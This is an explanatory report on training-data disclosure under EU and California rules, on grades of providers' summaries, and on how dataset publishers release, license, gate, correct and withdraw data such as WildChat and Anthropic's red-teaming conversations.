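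The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, collects these summaries and grades them. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) developed the grading method because the Commission's guidance gave outsiders no way to judge whether a summary was good enough. Each summary gets one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

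AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the lab had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 more were missing. The summaries were difficult to find. OpenAI, for example, had put its summary on a general help page, away from its model documentation. The summaries were often vague too. No provider named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for them, and most of those that used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, didn't state which edition. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a measure to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did.

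The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the training-data form, how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

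More summaries have appeared since, and the AI Accountability Lab's later tally, *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), includes 80, of which 64 are graded. In August MiniMax was the only Chinese provider with a summary, but the later tally also includes summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. This table gives some of the grades.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
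| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The lab lists another 46 models that it believes need a summary and don't have one. The list includes GPT-OSS, the open-weight OpenAI model that several teams have used to write instruction data. It is preliminary, because it isn't always clear which releases count as new models. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and might not need a second one if Sol is only a variant of Luna. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had warned that providers might present new models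 as updates to old ones to delay disclosure.

Nearly all of the systematic evidence on compliance comes from this one lab, which campaigns for fuller disclosure. Readers can easily check its factual findings, such as the absence of website names, against the summaries, but the grades depend more on the lab's own scoring rules.

Early disclosures in California have been just as general. Orr describes OpenAI's as a list of broad categories: public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. The list doesn't show whether a copyright holder's work is included or whether OpenAI trained on a particular public dataset.

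### Apertus 1.5's summary

The summary for Apertus 1.5, dated 17 July 2026, shows how much developers can disclose in the template and what the template leaves out. The Swiss National AI Institute reports 17 trillion tokens of text and names 18 public datasets of text, audio and images, each with a licence and a short description. It bought no data and used none from its own users. It also describes how it removed toxic documents, respected websites' opt-outs and tried to keep the model from memorising long passages.

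The team disclosed more than the template requires. For example, it named Multi_Legal_Pile, which supplied only about 1% of the text in the first two stages of the new training. But the summary lists no text instruction datasets. To find out which data was used to train Apertus to follow requests, readers have to look at the fine-tuning mixture, which the team has published, or at the team's separate list of datasets.

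Three answers on the form lack detail. The team ticked "yes" for synthetic data but named no generating models, although Xu and colleagues name several in their technical report. It also ticked "yes" for web crawlers without giving details. For "model dependencies" it entered "N/A", even though it made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 further. The 17 trillion tokens seem to include the 15 trillion used for version 1.0, so the total is probably right, but a reader could easily conclude that the team trained the new model from scratch.

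The missing crawler details greatly lowered the first grades for the Apertus 1.5 summary. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment from 5 August, gave it 54% for transparency (a C) and 61% for usefulness (a C+). The section on crawling received 2% and 0%, while the section on public datasets received full marks. The AI Accountability Lab (2026) had given the Apertus 1.0 summary 93% and 97%. The grades for version 1.5 have since risen to B+ and A+, perhaps because the lab rescores summaries when providers update them.

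In the August scores, a single tick box can greatly affect a grade. A provider that ticks "yes" for crawlers but gives no details loses many points, while one that ticks "no" has nothing more to explain in that section. The section on synthetic data received full marks for completeness even though it named no generating models. The grades are therefore a useful guide to which summaries are worth reading, but small differences between them mean little.

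Providers could fix some of these problems with little effort. In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) advise them to follow the template exactly and to link the summary from the model's README. The Apertus summary on Hugging Face was behind a form that asked for contact details, although the team had also put a public copy on GitHub.

### Contents without reasons

Orr argues that even a much more detailed list of contents would not make developers accountable, because it wouldn't explain their choices. People build datasets through trial and error, and many consequential decisions seem trivial at the time. Documentation written afterwards presents the process as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers can't see that the developers could have chosen differently. Orr's main example is web crawling. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run crawlers, but outsiders don't know how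 the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Earlier research has found that such choices can favour older, well-connected English-language sites.

The criticism also applies to instruction data. A list of contents would show that Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset contains harmful responses that annotators preferred, but not that the annotators were only choosing the less harmful of two responses. Anthropic did explain this, and someone who knows it before reusing the data is much less likely to treat the preferred responses as good examples.

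But many people mainly need to know what a dataset contains. A novelist checking whether a developer copied her book, or a company checking for datasets with non-commercial licences, has little use for the developer's reasons before getting an answer. Current disclosures often fail to describe even the contents, so it seems too early to conclude that more detail wouldn't help.

It would also be hard to write a law that gets developers to give honest reasons. AB 2013 already requires them to describe how their datasets serve the system's purpose, and a company can satisfy that with a sentence about making the model more helpful. A legal duty to explain every choice might well lead to more of the tidy stories Orr criticises. Records that a team makes as it works are more convincing, such as a policy written before anyone chose the datasets or a log of what each filter removed. Xu and colleagues'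 account of their failed training run is a good voluntary example because it includes the mistakes and what the team did about them.

Developers have objected that the laws already demand too much. xAI challenged AB 2013 in federal court, arguing that the Fifth Amendment protects its trade secrets from forced disclosure and that making it publish a summary violates its First Amendment right to free speech. The court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing, according to Orr.

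The trade secret argument has some force for a mixture as a whole. Anyone can download Dolly, but choosing the datasets and their proportions can take months of experiments, and a competitor could copy those choices in an afternoon. Neither law requires exact proportions, though, and the detail the EU form requires gives competitors very little. The form has only three size bands for text, and the middle one runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens. Pinsent Masons explains that providers can also describe unlicensed private datasets from third parties "in a general manner" unless the datasets are publicly known.

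Developers also object to the amount of work. Mahari and colleagues accept that crediting hundreds of sources takes real effort, and the EU has made some allowances for it. Small companies can list fewer of the websites they crawled. For models released before August 2025, providers can leave gaps where finding the information would be a disproportionate burden, as long as they state and justify each gap, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

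Small developers such as Pleias and OpenLLM France have published some of the best summaries, while far richer companies have published vague ones, so the burden of compliance doesn't explain the pattern very well. The risk of lawsuits is a more likely explanation. Pleias trains on openly licensed text and has little to fear from naming it, but a company that trained on copyrighted books or scraped websites could be giving evidence to people who might sue it. Orr also argues that copyright litigation rewards developers for disclosing as little as they can.

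## Releasing, restricting and withdrawing a dataset

A publisher can take a dataset offline in minutes but can't recall the copies others have made. So decisions about whether to release it, to whom and on what terms matter most before the first download.

### Whether to release

In 2022 Anthropic had a dataset of 38,961 conversations in which 324 paid crowdworkers had tried to make its models produce harmful responses, a practice known as red teaming. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives the company's reasons for and against publishing the dataset.

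The main reason for releasing the data was that other researchers could use the conversations to build safety classifiers and study how models fail. Few could afford to collect the same data themselves. The crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing brought the total to at least ten times that.

But someone could also train a deliberately harmful model on the conversations, or use them to find weaknesses in products already on the market. Readers might find the conversations upsetting. The team had removed the addresses, phone numbers and similar details its pattern search found, but the search could have missed some. Critics might also quote the worst responses to embarrass Anthropic, though that risk matters mainly to the company.

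The team read a sample and consulted academics and people at three companies that deployed language models. It published the dataset on GitHub, judging that the benefit to research outweighed the potential harm.

Releasing the data was probably right, though some of the arguments for it are weaker than they look. The data was expensive to produce, so its release helps honest researchers, but it is equally valuable to anyone with bad intentions. Ganguli and colleagues also cited GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher had trained on offensive forum posts that June, to show how easily someone can build a harmful model from public data. The example also suggests that withholding one more dataset would not have stopped such a person.

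The benefits of releasing a dataset are easier to see in hindsight than the harms. Meta, for example, used Anthropic's data to train the first version of Llama Guard, but anyone who trained a harmful model on the same data would have had little reason to say so publicly.

Ganguli and colleagues regretted deciding "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum where developers could discuss such releases with outsiders. They weighed the pros and cons of release as a yes-or-no question, but a publisher could also release a sample, share only a classifier trained on the data, or give the full dataset to approved researchers.

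### Choosing the terms

A publisher can release the parts of a dataset that it owns under a standard licence that most reusers already understand, or write its own terms to keep more control.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat | Apertus 1.5 fine-tuning mixture | *sharetrawl* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | Custom agreement | ODC-BY, a database licence that requires credit | Each source dataset's own licence | CC BY-NC 4.0 with extra conditions |
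| Access | After accepting the agreement | Open, except for the full version | Open | Maintainers approve each request |
| Toxic conversations | Included, with labels | Only in the full version | No separate toxic set | Included, with labels |
| Publisher can demand deletion | Yes, at any time | Not under ODC-BY | Not under standard open licences | Yes, for conversations it has removed |

The LMSYS agreement allows research and commercial development but forbids users from passing any of the data to others. The publisher can also order a user to delete every copy and confirm the deletion in writing, a power it would not have under Creative Commons licences or Apache 2.0.

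Custom terms are harder for reusers to work with. Jewitt and colleagues found 765 different licence descriptions in the supply chains they studied and could not match 495 of them, mostly custom or ambiguous ones, to any recognised licence. Software would be equally unable to match them, so somebody has to read the terms.

Strict terms don't guarantee compliance either. Choi and colleagues included prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in the training data for ExpGuard, which they released openly. Unless they had permission, that seems to conflict with LMSYS-Chat-1M's ban on transferring the data.

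Adding conditions to a standard licence can create contradictions. *sharetrawl* is released under CC BY-NC but forbids redistribution, which that licence allows for non-commercial purposes. CC BY-NC also forbids anyone who passes on licensed material from adding terms that restrict this right. That rule applies to *sharetrawl*'s maintainers, who received its ShareChat conversations under CC BY-NC. A publisher that wants to ban copying would do better to write its own agreement, after checking that the licences on its sources allow this.

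A mixture needs a different approach, because its publisher usually owns little of the text. Xu and colleagues list the licence of each part of the Apertus 1.5 mixture, so someone who objects to one licence can leave out that part and keep the rest. The team also altered many of the records. For example, it added descriptions of software tools to 131,557 conversations that didn't use any, so that the model would learn to ignore tools it didn't need. The team has to note its changes for any part under CC BY.

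About 250,000 examples in the Apertus mixture refer to the model by name, mostly in the instructions that precede a conversation. A developer who trains a different model on the mixture should remove or edit them, or the new model may introduce itself as Apertus. Publishers can make this easier by putting such examples in a separate file.

WildChat's split into two versions suits most people, because developers can download ordinary conversations without applying and people who study abuse can request the rest. But the ODC-BY licence covers rights in the database as a whole, not in its individual contents, so it doesn't resolve who owns the text that users typed.

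### Gated access

Visitors to a gated dataset's page can read the description but must request access to see or download the files. *Gated datasets*, from a copy of Hugging Face's documentation, explains that approval is automatic by default, so anyone who shares their contact details gets access immediately. Publishers can choose to review each request instead. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, publishers can also revoke a user's access at any time and download a report of who has access.

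Even automatic approval has some benefits. It keeps most web crawlers from copying the text into the next large pretraining dataset and stops people from coming across disturbing material by accident. Each user also agrees to the terms directly, which gives the publisher a contract to rely on. The publisher also learns whom to contact about a defect, which is perhaps the most useful benefit. The Apertus team gates its models partly for this reason, since the download form records that users accept its policy and lets the team send them updates.

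Gating is much less effective against a determined person, who can give a false name and keep the downloaded file after access is revoked. One careless user can also upload the whole dataset elsewhere. LMSYS-Chat-1M was gated, yet a leaked cloud key in it spread through about 18 copies.

Restricting access to a dataset mostly burdens honest researchers. Manual approval has no deadline, and a student who isn't at a well-known university may never get a reply. People who want to check a published result must also apply, so fewer will try. If the maintainers stop reviewing requests, new applicants can't get the dataset, even though nobody decided to withdraw it. The publisher also has to protect the personal details it collects from applicants.

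Manual approval of access requests is easiest to justify for conversations that could identify people or contain seriously harmful material. Automatic approval is a reasonable compromise for ordinary toxic text. Requiring approval for a dataset like Dolly, which employees wrote for publication, would inconvenience users and prevent very little harm.

### What Hugging Face requires and enforces

Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), uploaders promise that they own their content or have the right to post it. They also agree to cover the company's costs if someone makes a claim over it. Hugging Face can remove any content at its discretion.

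The terms also affect datasets with no licence. Anyone who makes a repository public gives every user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to copy, distribute and adapt the content "through our Services and functionalities". According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks website terms, this clause was still in the terms in May 2026. If the repository carries a customary licence, that licence is meant to keep governing the content.

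An unlicensed dataset on Hugging Face therefore comes with some permission, provided the uploader had the right to give it, but the extent of that permission is unclear. The clause plainly covers making a copy within the site, but training a model on a company's own computers may not count as using the data "through" Hugging Face's services. Publishers should say in a licence whether they allow training, rather than rely on a blank licence field to permit or forbid it.

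Hugging Face does not require uploaders to choose a recognised licence. According to a figure cited by Jewitt and colleagues, 74.7% of its datasets have no recognisable licence tag. If none of the standard options fits, as with most mixtures, an uploader can choose "other" and link to the full terms, but software that reads only the tag won't detect those terms.

The site's content policy matters more for chat logs. It prohibits sexual content involving minors, private information about others shared without their permission, and material that infringes intellectual property rights, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. A strict reading of the ban on private information could cover any chat log in which users mention friends or colleagues.

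There are two main routes for complaints:

- **Copyright.** A rights holder can send a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law on online takedowns. Hugging Face may then disable the content, and the uploader can contest the decision with a counter-notice (ConductAtlas summarises the procedure). Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives.
- **Other problems.** Anyone can report a repository, but Hugging Face's *Moderation* page warns that this opens a public discussion. That works well for a wrong licence label. It is a poor way to report a stranger's home address, because the report tells everyone where to look.

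After a report, Hugging Face can make the repository less visible, ask the owner to make it private, gate it or disable it. The company prefers to let users and repository owners settle disputes, "intervening only when necessary" (Hugging Face, *Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). This allows for honest mistakes, but prohibited material can stay up for a long time. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found image models on the site that clearly violated the policy. Those were models, not datasets, but a name in a million conversations is much harder to notice than a file with an explicit title.

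### Correcting and withdrawing data

Hugging Face and GitHub keep the earlier versions of every file, so after an ordinary correction a researcher can still download the exact version used in an older experiment. But deleting somebody's phone number from the latest version leaves it in the earlier ones.

A workable procedure for a reported defect is:

1. Check the report, and block downloads immediately if the data could put someone at risk.
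2. Correct the current version and give it a new number.
3. For personal information or illegal material, delete the earlier versions too. For a wrong answer or label, keep them.
4. Search for duplicates and translations of the same record.
5. Announce the change on the dataset's page and write to known users and to anyone who has republished the data, without repeating the deleted details.

*sharetrawl* lets people ask its maintainers to remove a conversation they took part in or hold rights in. The maintainers delete it at the next weekly update and also erase the version history. They record the removal only as a hash of the conversation's web address. The dataset's users have agreed to delete any conversation the maintainers tell them about.

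However, the person has to post the request on the dataset's public discussion page with a link to the conversation, which draws attention to the text they want removed. A private email address would be better. Erasing the history also prevents anyone from downloading the version used in an earlier study.

The EU's GDPR requires some of these steps. People can in many cases have their personal data erased, and a publisher that has made the data public must then take reasonable steps to tell other organisations using it about the request. The publisher must also inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This is fairly easy for a gated dataset, which has an access list, but the publisher of an open dataset may only be able to post a notice on the dataset's page.

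#### Withdrawing a whole dataset

Removing a dataset doesn't cancel the permission that earlier users received. Creative Commons licences and Apache 2.0 are expressly irrevocable, so people who have a copy can keep using and sharing it under the same conditions. This applies only if the publisher had the right to license the data. Books3, a collection of pirated books, was labelled with the MIT licence, but the label gave downloaders no permission to use the books. The Danish Rights Alliance forced the withdrawal of Books3 in 2023, but this did not change the models that developers had already trained on it.

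A DOI, a permanent identifier that researchers use in citations, can make a dataset harder to withdraw. In the forum post *Is there a way to delete/hide a published Dataset with assigned DOI?*, a user describes a dataset that an organisation built from several permissively licensed ones. The owner of one source later withdrew its licence and prohibited republication, but the organisation could neither delete its dataset nor make it private because it had a DOI. If the original licence was irrevocable, the organisation was probably in a better legal position than it feared. Another forum thread, *Delete a repository with DOI*, explains that only Hugging Face's staff can remove such a repository. It is safer to request a DOI after the first round of corrections, when the obvious defects have been found.

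Announcing a withdrawal in advance can also prompt people to make copies. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai said it would ban models of real people and gave uploaders a short time before removing them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users organised an archive and re-uploaded the models to Hugging Face. A publisher withdrawing data for safety or privacy reasons should therefore remove it first and explain afterwards.

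### How WildChat changed after release

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has relicensed and cleaned WildChat since releasing it. In June 2024 it replaced the ImpACT licence, which restricted how the dataset could be used, with ODC-BY, and applied the new licence to copies people had already downloaded. An online directory of datasets for economists also lists WildChat under ODC-BY.

Ai2 had made the same change to its pretraining dataset, Dolma. It told existing users in *Making a switch* that they didn't need to download the data again and could keep the old licence on anything they had derived from it. Relaxing a licence is easy because people with old copies lose nothing. Ai2 could not have tightened an irrevocable licence in the same way.

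The clean-ups were harder to apply to existing copies. In late July 2024 Ai2 removed the conversations flagged as toxic from the open version but kept them in the restricted one. In October it deleted only the conversations in which researchers had found and reported personal or sensitive details. Measurements by Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that many similar conversations probably remained.

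The documentation for Unity, a shared research cluster at the University of Massachusetts, lists an older copy of Zhao and colleagues' dataset. Staff downloaded it on 18 July 2024, shortly before the first clean-up, from another user's Hugging Face account rather than Ai2's. Unless that user or the staff made the same deletions themselves, the copy still contains the conversations that Ai2 removed. Researchers who load it from the cluster would have no particular reason to visit Ai2's page and read about the changes.

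Other datasets, including ExpGuard's training data and the Apertus 1.0 mixture, also contain WildChat conversations. Their publishers would have to compare their records with Ai2's current version to find out which conversations Ai2 has deleted. Before training on a local copy of WildChat, a developer should check when it was downloaded and from whose account, and replace it if it is older than the latest correction.
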